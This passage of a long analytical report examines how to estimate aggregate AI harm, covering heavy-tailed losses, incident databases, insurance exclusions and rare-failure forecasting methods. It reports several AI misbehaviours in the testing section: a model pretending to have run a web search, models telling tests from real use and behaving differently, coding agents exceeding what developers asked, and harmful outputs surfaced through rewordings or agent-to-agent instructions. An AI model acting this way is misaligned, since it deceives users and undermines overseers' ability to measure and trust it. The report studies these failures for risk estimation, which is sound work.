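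Pooling companies of different sizes can have a similar effect. Chen and Wang note that company sizes roughly follow a power law with α near 1. Even if no bank could lose more than a tenth of its value at once, the pooled losses of many banks could have an α near 1 because a few banks are enormous. A small bank that used the pooled estimate would greatly overstate its own risk. But the heavy tail does belong in an estimate of losses across the whole industry, because that total includes the enormous banks.

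Chen and Wang defend infinite-mean models by pointing to losses from wildfires, marine insurance and corporate fraud, where fitted values of α lie between 0.65 and 0.9. But a good fit is weak evidence about a distant cap on losses, because the largest recorded losses are usually well below it.

The dispute matters more when the cap on losses is far above the losses seen so far. For data breaches the cap may be fairly close, since the number of people with accounts to expose is limited, and a 2013 breach at Yahoo affected all 3 billion of its accounts. An infinite mean in a model fitted to breaches then mostly reflects the analyst's failure to include the limit. For nuclear accidents, Wheatley and colleagues point to the value of property in New York or Zurich, both of which had a working plant nearby in 2015 (the one near New York closed in 2021), and think losses could reach tens of trillions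 of dollars. Such a loss would be about a hundred times the damage from Fukushima, so the expected total depends heavily on accidents that have never happened.

### How far the comparison with AI reaches

The CrowdStrike outage is the closest parallel, because a model provider can also send a faulty update to many customers at once. The provider might recover more easily, since it can restore the earlier model on its own servers. But AI agents may have sent thousands of mistaken payments by then, and restoring the model would not bring the money back. An analyst could reasonably use the outage to build a scenario, with new estimates of how long the fault would last and how much of the damage could be reversed.

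The records are less useful for estimating α for AI. An insurer might use the severity of ordinary data breaches to estimate the severity of breaches that an AI agent causes, if the agent exposes the same kinds of data. Reactor accidents can't be used in a similar way, because their damage depends on radiation and on who lives nearby.

Frequency is even harder to estimate for AI. Wheatley and colleagues could divide the number of nuclear accidents by the number of reactors in operation, about 390, but they needed 45 years of records to collect roughly a hundred accidents above $20 million. Nobody has a comparable count of AI deployments, and AI models change too quickly for a 45-year record to describe the ones in use.

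The cap on losses is also less certain for AI. A bank's owners cannot lose more than the bank is worth, though its customers and the public may lose more. A reactor contains a known amount of radioactive material at a fixed location. A widely used AI model has no obvious limit, because one fault could cause losses in many industries and countries at once. If AI losses had an α of 0.6, an analyst who set the cap a hundred times too low would underestimate the expected total by a factor of about six.

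## What AI incident records and insurers' behaviour show

AI has databases of harmful incidents and a young insurance market, but no loss records like those of banks or nuclear plants. The databases record how many events occurred and how severe they were, but usually not the losses in dollars. The cover that insurers offer or refuse is indirect evidence of how large they think AI losses could be and how many could occur at once.

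### What the databases contain

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) AI Incident Tracker held 1,498 incidents on 10 June 2026. As Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) explain in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, each incident has severity ratings for ten kinds of harm, including physical, financial, environmental and privacy harm. Each kind has separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description, so each incident has 30 ratings, with no common unit for adding them up.

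Malicious use is the largest category, with 567 incidents, and testing only for system failures would miss it. Another 314 incidents involve failures or limitations of the AI systems themselves.

How common each harm appears depends on the database. In the MIT tracker, misinformation accounts for 196 incidents, or 13%. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), however, reports as a main finding that misinformation dominates AI incidents. The two probably classify similar events differently, since a deepfake in a scam could count as misinformation or as malicious use. RAND also found that intellectual property disputes dominate AI lawsuits, so an estimate based on court cases would differ from both.

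Few of these records describe the deployments an analyst would want to add up. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that deploy AI barely appear. Some of the largest known costs don't come from any deployment. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over books it had copied, and it would have owed that money however its customers used its models. An analyst adding up harm across deployments needs to count such losses separately.

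Recorded AI incidents are increasing quickly, but the increase is a poor measure of how fast harm is growing. Martin Eling, an insurance economist, examined four databases of incidents and lawsuits and found annual growth of 29.7% to 62.2%. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, he warned against reading these figures as actuarial loss estimates, because they also reflect wider use of AI and changes in what people report.

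### Why severity ratings cannot give a tail index

Suppose a database has 1,000 incidents rated 3 or higher, 100 rated 4 or higher and 10 rated 5. Incidents become ten times rarer with each step up the scale. To calculate a tail index from these counts, an analyst must decide how much larger the losses are at each step.

| Increase in loss per step | Implied α | Expected loss without a cap |
|---|---|---|
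| 5 times | 1.43 | finite |
| 10 times | 1 | infinite |
| 100 times | 0.5 | infinite |

The counts are the same in every row, so they can't show which row is right. A scale with dollar boundaries would solve this problem, because analysts can estimate α from grouped losses if they know the boundaries. But the top level would usually have no upper limit and would contain few incidents. Many harms in the tracker, such as damage to democracy, also have no agreed price.

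Giudici and colleagues use the ratings to rank kinds of harm instead. They start from the Gini index, economists' measure of income inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when a few people have nearly everything. To handle direct, indirect and inferred harm together, they use a Lorenz zonoid, a geometric shape that compares each possible group's share of the observations with its share of each score's total. In their worked example of five observations with two scores each, the largest observation is 20% of the data but accounts for 37% of one score's total and 31% of the other's.

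Giudici and colleagues found that their two indices were highest for environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms. They suggest, reasonably, that these categories may deserve closer examination by anyone setting priorities.

The ranking can't give an expected total, though, because a standard Gini index stays the same if every loss becomes a thousand times larger. If the data were dollar losses from a Pareto distribution with α above 1, the index would show how heavy the tail is, since it would equal 1/(2α − 1), or 0.50 for α = 1.5 and 0.83 for α = 1.1. This formula doesn't apply to severity ratings.

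### Incidents per unit of use

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, is the most ambitious attempt to relate AI incidents to use. It estimates that incidents grew by about 100% a year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over that period. The measure is modelled on deaths per mile driven, a road-safety statistic. The paper's lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance.

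The incident index is an average of four series:

- generative AI incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports and volunteers
- OpenAI's figures for complaints, moderation actions and reports to a child-protection centre
- Anthropic's figures for banned accounts and reports to the same centre
- lawsuits involving generative AI, of which 173 were filed in the three years

The usage index averages five series: users of Google's Gemini, users of ChatGPT, messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models process, and companies' spending on access to models. Company spending counts twice, to balance the measures of consumer use. AIUC set each series to 1 in 2023 where data existed. By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26.

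AIUC recalculated the indices without each series in turn to see whether one source drove the result. Incidents per unit of use in 2025 then ranged from 11% to 31% of the 2023 level. It also left out two series at a time. Across all 45 versions, incidents per unit of use fell in all but one. That version measured incidents using only the two AI companies' disclosures, and much of their 2023 data was missing.

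These checks show that the result doesn't depend on any single series, but they can't correct an error that several series share. Public incident reports roughly doubled while spending on model access grew 25-fold. Journalists and volunteers would have had to report 25 times as many incidents to keep the ratio of reports to spending level, so their limited attention could explain much of its fall. AIUC itself suspects that under-reporting is growing as AI becomes routine.

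Other biases work in the opposite direction. A company that invests in detecting misuse finds more of it, and a banned account may represent harm that the company prevented. AIUC therefore thinks the company disclosures make the decline look smaller than it was. AIUC calls the incident index a very noisy signal because company disclosures, media reports and lawsuits measure such different things.

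One comparison uses incidents and activity from the same company, OpenAI. From 2024 to 2025, its moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so incidents per message fell by about 12%. The main index fell by more than half each year on average. AIUC suggests that better detection may explain the difference, but the comparison gives little support for a fall as large as 80%.

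AIUC doesn't claim to have measured an absolute incident rate. It has only three annual data points, mostly from consumer use, whereas its report is mainly about companies' AI agents. The finding that use grew faster than recorded incidents is fairly secure, but it is much less certain that AI became five times safer per use.

### Falling frequency and rising severity

AIUC also argues that the worst incidents are getting worse. Its example from 2022 is an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy that the airline later had to honour. By 2025, a solar company was suing Google over false statements in AI-generated search results. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) puts that claim at $110 million or more. AIUC expects some of the lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots to settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each.

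A rise in the largest loss is weak evidence of a heavier tail, because the largest loss tends to grow with the number of losses. If incidents became 3.77 times as common and their sizes still followed a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1, the largest loss in a year would typically be about 3.3 times as large. The increase from one airline discount to $110 million is far greater, but AIUC chose these cases as illustrations, and $110 million is what the solar company demanded, which may differ greatly from what it lost.

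If severity is rising, the fall in incidents per use may not reduce expected harm, which is the amount of use times incidents per unit of use times the average loss per incident. The table combines AIUC's indices with an invented change in the tail. It assumes that losses follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 in 2023 and that the minimum loss stays the same, and it sets expected harm in 2023 to 1.

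| α in 2025 | Average loss per incident | Expected harm per unit of use | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 3.8 |
| 1.1 | 3.7 | 0.72 | 14 |
| 1.05 | 7 | 1.4 | 26 |

A company whose use of AI stayed constant would be better off in the first two rows and worse off in the third. The median loss would be only 22% higher in the third row than in the first, so the company would get little warning from its ordinary incidents.

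For society, the expected total rises in every row because use grew so much. It would have fallen only if the average loss per incident had dropped by more than 73%. Harm per use would have risen if the average loss had grown more than about fivefold, or from about threefold to ninefold using the range from AIUC's own checks. AIUC notes that the decline in its ratio implies nothing about the distribution of losses, so its data can't show whether the average loss passed that threshold.

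### Rules that judge incidents one at a time

Governments are starting to require AI companies to report serious incidents, which should eventually provide better data. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) compared the thresholds in several such rules and tested their own framework on ten incidents. They found that rules assessing each incident individually miss harm that builds up across many small ones.

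| Rule | Main thresholds | Treatment of related incidents |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, for developers of frontier AI | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Refers to "a single incident", with no provision for adding them |
| EU AI Act | Serious harm to health and certain other harms | Recognises that problems can spread, but has no working test for patterns |
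| DORA, the EU's rule on computer failures in finance | Includes 100,000 clients affected, or a cost above €100,000 | Requires companies to combine incidents with the same root cause |

If a faulty model cost 5,000 companies $400,000 each, the total would be $2 billion. The losses would exceed a $1 billion threshold if they were counted as one incident, but not if they were counted as 5,000. The CrowdStrike outage similarly spread billions of dollars in losses over many companies.

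DORA handles this better, but only within one company. If a bank's AI agent made 30 mistaken payments of €5,000 because of one fault, the bank would count them together as €150,000, which is above the cost threshold. If 30 banks each made one such payment, a regulator would have to notice the shared cause and combine their reports.

Two of the ten test cases involved harm on a very large scale. At its peak, xAI's chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 sexualised deepfakes an hour without the consent of the people shown. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A single image or conversation would rate below the threshold for escalation, but Gomez and colleagues' framework groups related incidents, and it flagged both cases.

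The severity of the harm remained unclear after grouping. Neither case reached level 4 out of 5 on the severity scale's numerical descriptions for any one kind of harm. Both reached level 3 for several kinds at once, but the scale had no way to combine them, so the decision to escalate involved judgment.

Many of OpenAI's 500,000 users would also have had the same symptoms without ChatGPT, so 500,000 is not the number of people it harmed. Gomez and colleagues point out that examining one conversation can't settle whether ChatGPT caused a user's symptoms. Comparing similar groups with different levels of use might show how much it contributed. If so, the total harm would be easier to estimate than the harm to any individual.

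For this kind of continuing harm, they propose copying banks, which monitor fraud losses against a normal level and respond when losses exceed a set tolerance. This would also help in estimating the expected total, because a harm that happens to thousands of people every week gives an analyst far more data than a disaster that has never happened. Rules built around single events leave out this continuing harm.

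The rules also leave out many near misses, because most of their triggers require actual harm. One test case, a security flaw in a platform for AI agents, did little damage (rated 2 to 3) but could have reached 4 or 5 if attackers had exploited it. Near misses help analysts estimate rare losses because they happen more often than the disasters they resemble. A rule meant to trigger an emergency response can reasonably ignore most of them, but an analyst who treated the resulting reports as a complete loss record would underestimate total losses.

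### How one event could cause many claims

Insurers also have to decide what counts as one event. Policies contain aggregation clauses, which combine related claims and so determine how much the insurer pays. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the World Trade Center towers counted as one event or two. AIUC thinks AI policies may need to specify, for example, whether many errors from one faulty dataset count as a single loss.

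The best-known reason to expect simultaneous claims is that many companies depend on the same models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. Elsewhere it describes the figure as their share of the market for business access to models, so it only approximates their share of deployments. If the three companies split 80% equally, a fault at one could affect about 27% of deployments.

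AIUC lists six sources of accumulation risk:

| Source | Example or evidence |
|---|---|
| Changes in the law | One court ruling could expand liability for many companies |
| Cloud companies | Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply about 60% of the cloud services that AI agents rely on |
| Shared applications and tools | A security flaw affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform |
| Model providers | OpenAI made ChatGPT excessively flattering in a 2025 update, and reversed it a week later |
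| Weaknesses common to most AI systems | Researchers have demonstrated malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent |
| Interactions between agents | In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot read users' posts about its "evil" persona, which made the persona easier to elicit |

RAND counts five mechanisms that could cause losses across several types of insurance. The differences between them matter because switching to another provider, for example, would protect a company from a faulty model update but not from a court ruling.

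So far, none of these mechanisms has caused a catastrophic insured loss from AI. AIUC considers the current accumulation risk low, or manageable through exclusions, but expects this to change quickly. It notes that most application developers keep a backup model from another provider, and that each provider runs several models that fail in different ways. A backup helps most in an outage, which the company notices at once, and less when a model keeps running but makes subtle mistakes.

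Market share is also an imperfect guide to which systems will fail together, since sharing a provider made no significant difference in the trading experiment by Ross and colleagues.

### Exclusions and limits

The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning the policy neither expressly covers nor excludes it. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, reports RAND's central finding that most of the market hasn't declared a position on AI losses. An insurer with silent policies could face thousands of claims from one model failure without having charged for the risk.

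Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion for generative AI to general liability policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes widely used policy forms and is part of the data company Verisk, drafted the exclusion. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. State regulators approved over 80% of insurers' requests. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

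These numbers overstate how much cover insurers have withdrawn, because filing an exclusion only gives an insurer the option to use it. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the insurance group AIG said it adopts the standard forms automatically. The number of policies renewed with an exclusion would be better evidence.

A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI, but with low limits. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone offered it.

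A limit on each policy protects an insurer from one very large claim, but not from many claims at once. If a faulty model caused 1,000 customers to claim $50 million each, the insurer would owe $50 billion. To avoid this, it would need to cap its total payments for one event or exclude failures of the underlying model. Low policy limits are therefore evidence that insurers fear large or unpredictable individual losses. An exclusion for model providers' failures would be better evidence that they fear many claims from the same cause.

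AIUC recommends that kind of targeted exclusion, and some AI policies already exclude large-scale outages at model providers. But the standard exclusion covers generative AI in general, including a mistake by one company's chatbot that affects nobody else, so it doesn't show that insurers are worried about shared failures in particular.

Some people in the industry give accumulation as their reason. Leung and colleagues cite an Aon executive's view that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but couldn't readily price a provider's mistake that hit many customers at once. After comparing 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, they concluded that dependence on a few models was the only truly new obstacle to insuring AI. Bolivar reports a similar warning from the broker Gallagher Re in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*.

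### Other explanations for insurers' caution

Insurers would hesitate to cover AI even if every loss were independent, because they have so little data. CSIS cites a 2025 assessment of generative AI against nine traditional criteria for insurability. Generative AI failed three outright: the maximum possible loss, the frequency of losses, and the insurer's access to information about its customers. The last two failures reflect missing information, while the first could reflect accumulation, a heavy tail in individual losses, or both. The Actuary's *Insights* likewise rates the predictability of generative AI losses as low, because the technology's outputs can cause unusual kinds of harm.

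If insurers mainly lack data, they should raise their limits as claims show them what typical losses cost. If they mainly fear accumulation, where one failure causes losses for many policyholders at once, a few years without such a failure should reassure them much less, because insurers can learn little about shared failures from independent claims. The market for AI cover is too new to tell which explanation is right.

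Broad exclusions may also be easier to enforce. To apply a narrow exclusion for model failures, an insurer must determine whether a loss came from the provider's model or from the way the provider's customer set it up. AIUC says this is often impossible without detailed records of what the system did. An insurer could therefore exclude all generative AI simply to avoid disputes over what caused a loss.

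Legal uncertainty may also explain insurers' caution. US law shields websites from much liability for what their users post, but that protection may not extend to AI companies, whose systems help create the content. Policies define AI differently, and a company whose policy doesn't mention AI may have to go to court to learn whether it is covered. This explanation overlaps with accumulation risk, because an insurer unsure how courts will treat one chatbot is also unsure about thousands of similar ones, and one ruling could resolve all those cases against it.

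Many of the people who warn about AI losses also profit from insuring them. PYMNTS reports that some people in the industry consider AIUC's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. Munich Re's head of AI insurance has predicted that exclusions will create "repurchase demand", as companies buy back the cover they lost. Testudo, another AI insurer, compiled the data CSIS uses to show a 978% rise in generative AI lawsuits between 2021 and 2025.

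AIUC's two main findings suit its business. A falling incident rate suggests AI is safe enough to insure, and rising severity suggests companies need insurance. This is a reason to check the evidence, and AIUC makes checking easier by publishing its method and listing the method's weaknesses. The report's coauthors include employees of insurers, AI developers and RAND, but the report states that they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

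Some firms also have a commercial interest in opposing AI exclusions. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, represents companies that want cover. It called exclusions a "backward step" and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. Many insurers also seem unworried. In a survey of the Lloyd's of London market, nearly half of respondents thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in a separate survey only one in five businesses reported having mature controls for autonomous agents. If insurers are complacent, their willingness to cover AI under ordinary policies isn't evidence that the risk is small.

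### Losses above $50 billion

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that private insurers will offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than $50 billion and almost none for larger ones. The $50 billion threshold is a rule of thumb. For comparison, the report puts US losses at tens of billions of dollars for the CrowdStrike outage, about $150 billion for the 2001 attacks and $20 trillion for COVID-19. AIUC suggests that AI developers could insure one another up to a limit, as nuclear plant operators do, with governments covering the largest losses.

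It also argues that insurers can price rare disasters with little data, because nuclear insurers were estimating accident risk with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s. Those insurers sent engineers to inspect plants, and AI insurers could do something similar. But nuclear policies limited how much the insurer would pay, while an estimate of total harm to society must also include losses above those limits.

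The share of expected losses that private insurance would not cover depends on how heavy the tail is. Suppose AI losses follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1 million and no cap. Losses above $50 billion would account for 0.4% of the expected total if the tail exponent α is 1.5 and for 34% if α is 1.1. In the second case, even a mature insurance market would not price about a third of the expected harm.

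The size of these losses may depend partly on insurers. AIUC estimates that an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars over five years if insurers withdrew cover and businesses stopped adopting AI. It cites 2001 as a precedent, when the loss of terrorism insurance grounded aircraft and halted construction projects. An analyst who had the right probability but counted only direct damage would put the loss at a small fraction of AIUC's figure.

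## What tests on models can forecast about deployment

Incident databases record harm only after it happens, but developers can test a model before release to forecast how often it will misbehave. Some methods can now estimate failure rates far too low to show up in an ordinary test, though their accuracy depends on how closely the test queries resemble real use. These methods forecast failures but not the size of the losses that result.

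### Expected failures and the chance of at least one

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that safety tests typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. A failure too rare to appear in a test may therefore happen every day after release.

If a model fails on average once per million queries and receives a million queries, the expected number of failures is 1. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. The average is 1 even though there are no failures about 37% of the time, because there are sometimes two or more.

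Papers sometimes treat these two numbers as the same. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) treats them as approximately equal in a footnote about this example. The approximation is accurate only when the expected number is much smaller than 1.

| Queries | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
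| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | almost 100% |

Adding each deployment's expected number of failures gives the expected total, but adding each deployment's chance of a failure overstates the chance of at least one. Suppose two independent deployments each handle a million queries, and each query has a one-in-a-million chance of failure. Each deployment has a 63% chance of at least one failure. Together they have 2 expected failures and an 86% chance of at least one. If every failure costs $1,000, the expected loss is $2,000. If the first failure does all the damage, as when a model reveals a secret, the expected loss is 86% of that damage.

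### When a test finds no failures

A test without failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate were 0.15%, a model would still have a 5% chance of getting through 2,000 independent runs without a failure. Passing all 2,000 runs therefore rules out rates above 0.15% with 95% confidence, but a rate just below that would mean almost 1,500 failures per million queries.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) compares a coding model before and after extra training on secure code. Confirming that the training had helped took a few hundred thousand runs, because two thousand runs of each version typically produced no failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a 10% standard error takes about 10 million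 runs.

These calculations assume independent results. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that 2,000 dependent observations can be far less informative than 2,000 independent trials. If every pair of results had a correlation of 0.01, the 2,000 observations would be only as informative as about 95 independent trials.

Kim and colleagues varied the names and numbers in school maths problems and found that failures depended strongly on which ones were used. For one problem, 82% of the failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. A majority vote over many runs removed random errors but left errors like this one. A company that checks a model's answer by asking again may therefore get the same mistake, and so may every other customer who asks the same question.

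### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues extract more information from each query by measuring how close it comes to causing a failure. Their method has four steps.

1. For each test query, estimate the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that a single response shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
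4. Extend the line to find the score that one query in n exceeds, ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back into a probability.

Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect a straight line. If the line is straight, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest p by the same factor.

Suppose in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1 in 100 have a p of at least 1 in a million and the top 1 in 1,000 have a p of at least 1 in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of p has gone from −6 to −4, which is a factor of 2/3. Applying the same factor for each further tenfold increase in queries gives −2.67, −1.78 and −1.19. The forecast for p is about 1 in 460 for the top query in 10,000, 1 in 60 for the top query in 100,000 and 1 in 15 for the top query in a million.

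Jones and colleagues forecast three measures of risk for a deployment with n queries:

- Worst-query risk is the highest p among the n queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose p exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.5.
- Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of the n responses shows the behaviour, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The expected number of failures is the sum of all the p's, which differs from each of these quantities. In the example, a deployment with a million queries has a worst-query risk of about 7%, an aggregate risk of about 74% and 1.3 expected failures. More than 90% of the expected failures come from queries rarer than 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the average p in the test by a million would give about 0.2 expected failures. As with heavy-tailed losses, the observed average is usually too low.

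### How accurate the forecasts were

For each of 19 chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries seeking dangerous information. They used tests of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for four versions of Anthropic's Claude. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while forecasts from a log-normal fit to the whole test set were too low 72% of the time. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they make a model look safer than it is.

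The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by a factor of roughly 3,000 or more on average.

Most of these experiments used the probability of one specific wording as a proxy for harmful output, because it takes little computation. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete responses instead. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would produce the behaviour in more than half of its responses.

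The method did worse on messages from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to chatbot messages that a public dataset marks as toxic, and forecast the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst message was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, which they chose for its large error, they used 250 messages to make a forecast for 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

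One possible reason is that real messages are more varied. Jones and colleagues generated all the queries about a substance in the same way, so a small sample resembled the rest. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the forecast can be far too low when deployment includes a rare kind of query that the test lacks. If one query in 100 million is of a dangerous kind, a test of a million queries will probably contain none, while a deployment of 10 billion will contain about 100. Extrapolation cannot correct for a kind of query that is absent from the test data and unrelated to the queries in it.

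Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model until its worst scores follow the line. In one experiment, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also lowered the worst-case risk. They caution that training might lower a model's score without making it safer, for example if the model misbehaves later in its reply, after the part that the score measures.

### Importance sampling

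Jones and colleagues' method needs an estimate of p for each query, and each estimate can take thousands of responses when p is small. Angell and colleagues reduce that number with importance sampling. They sample from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

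Suppose the original model responds harmfully to a query 1 time in 10,000, and the alteration makes each harmful response 1,000 times more likely. Among 500 responses from the altered model, about 50 are harmful, and each has a weight of 1/1,000. The estimated rate for the original model is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 responses from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones.

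Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. They also showed why a single response per request is a poor test. With one response to each of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave a harmful response to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 responses to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. A request can count toward that 74% even if it rarely produces a harmful response. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 per try, the chance of at least one harmful response in 10,000 tries is 63%.

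Small changes in wording also shifted the probability of a harmful response, often by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues tested this by having another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. In one extreme case, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to about 1 in 700. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the rate across all users. Estimates from 30% of the rewordings did predict the worst risks in the other 70%, but this was an easy test because versions of the same requests appeared in both groups.

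Long responses make importance sampling less reliable. For each token (a word or part of a word), the original model's probability is divided by the altered model's, and the response's weight is the product of these ratios. If the original model's probability is 1% higher at each of 1,000 tokens, the weight is about 21,000. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that the weights can become heavy-tailed. When the altered model seldom produces one form of the failure, most samples miss that form and the estimate is too low.

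Yang and colleagues estimated probabilities as low as 1 in a billion, but only for small models. Their main tests covered responses of up to 50 tokens and simple events, such as a particular token appearing, whose true probability they could calculate another way.

Reichherzer and colleagues also use an altered model, but they combine importance sampling with extrapolation from a version in which the failure is common. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. With about 1,000 graded responses, the method could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000. Extrapolation can also miss some forms of failure. A commenter on Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes a model that can insult users with either of two words. If the alteration makes only one word more common, the extrapolation misses insults that use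 the other.

### Simulating a deployment

A precise failure rate is of little use in estimating total harm if the test queries differ from those in deployment. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often 12 models produce extremely long or repetitive responses to artificially generated prompts. Their estimates varied substantially with how they generated the prompts, and they warn against reading the estimates as deployment rates.

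In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used real ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. They took conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next response. An automated grader checked these responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and after release the researchers compared the forecast rates with the actual ones. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

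Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

Overall, the simulation worked about as well as assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one, and it beat that assumption for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It was more useful when rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the assumption in 8 of 11 cases. Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering could improve the forecasts considerably.

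Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave differently. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of traditional test runs as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated deployments was close to the rate for real conversations.

Sample size still limits what a simulation can find. A simulation of 1 million conversations has a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. The main study excluded business accounts and companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models, so its accuracy may not carry over to deployments such as customer-service agents.

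### Long agent tasks

An agent may take hundreds of actions that read or change files and other systems, so letting an untested model act on real systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to forecast. Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees and had another model simulate the result of each action, with access to the original code and records of past actions. When they asked a model to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. This is good evidence that the simulation is realistic, although GPT-5.4 both simulated the results and judged them. It is weaker evidence that the simulation can forecast rare, serious failures.

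*Beyond pass@1* (2026), a framework for assessing reliability on long tasks, measures how likely an agent is to succeed in every one of several runs. If the runs are independent, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure.

Real sessions are not independent. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyzes 20,574 sessions for problems such as misreading what the developer wanted or doing more than they asked. After a session with such a problem, the next session on the same project had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without one. If those rates stayed constant and only the previous session mattered, about 41% of sessions would have a problem. Compared with independent sessions at the same 41% rate, this dependence would leave the average number of problem sessions in five at 2.1 but raise the chance of five clean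 sessions from 7% to 11%.

Grading is another source of error. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that current models could not reliably find the first mistake in runs of 20 to 200 steps. When failures are rare, even a good grader can report far more false alarms than real failures. If 1 run in a million fails and the grader wrongly flags 1 successful run in 1,000, it will report about 1,000 failures per million runs.

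### From failure rates to losses

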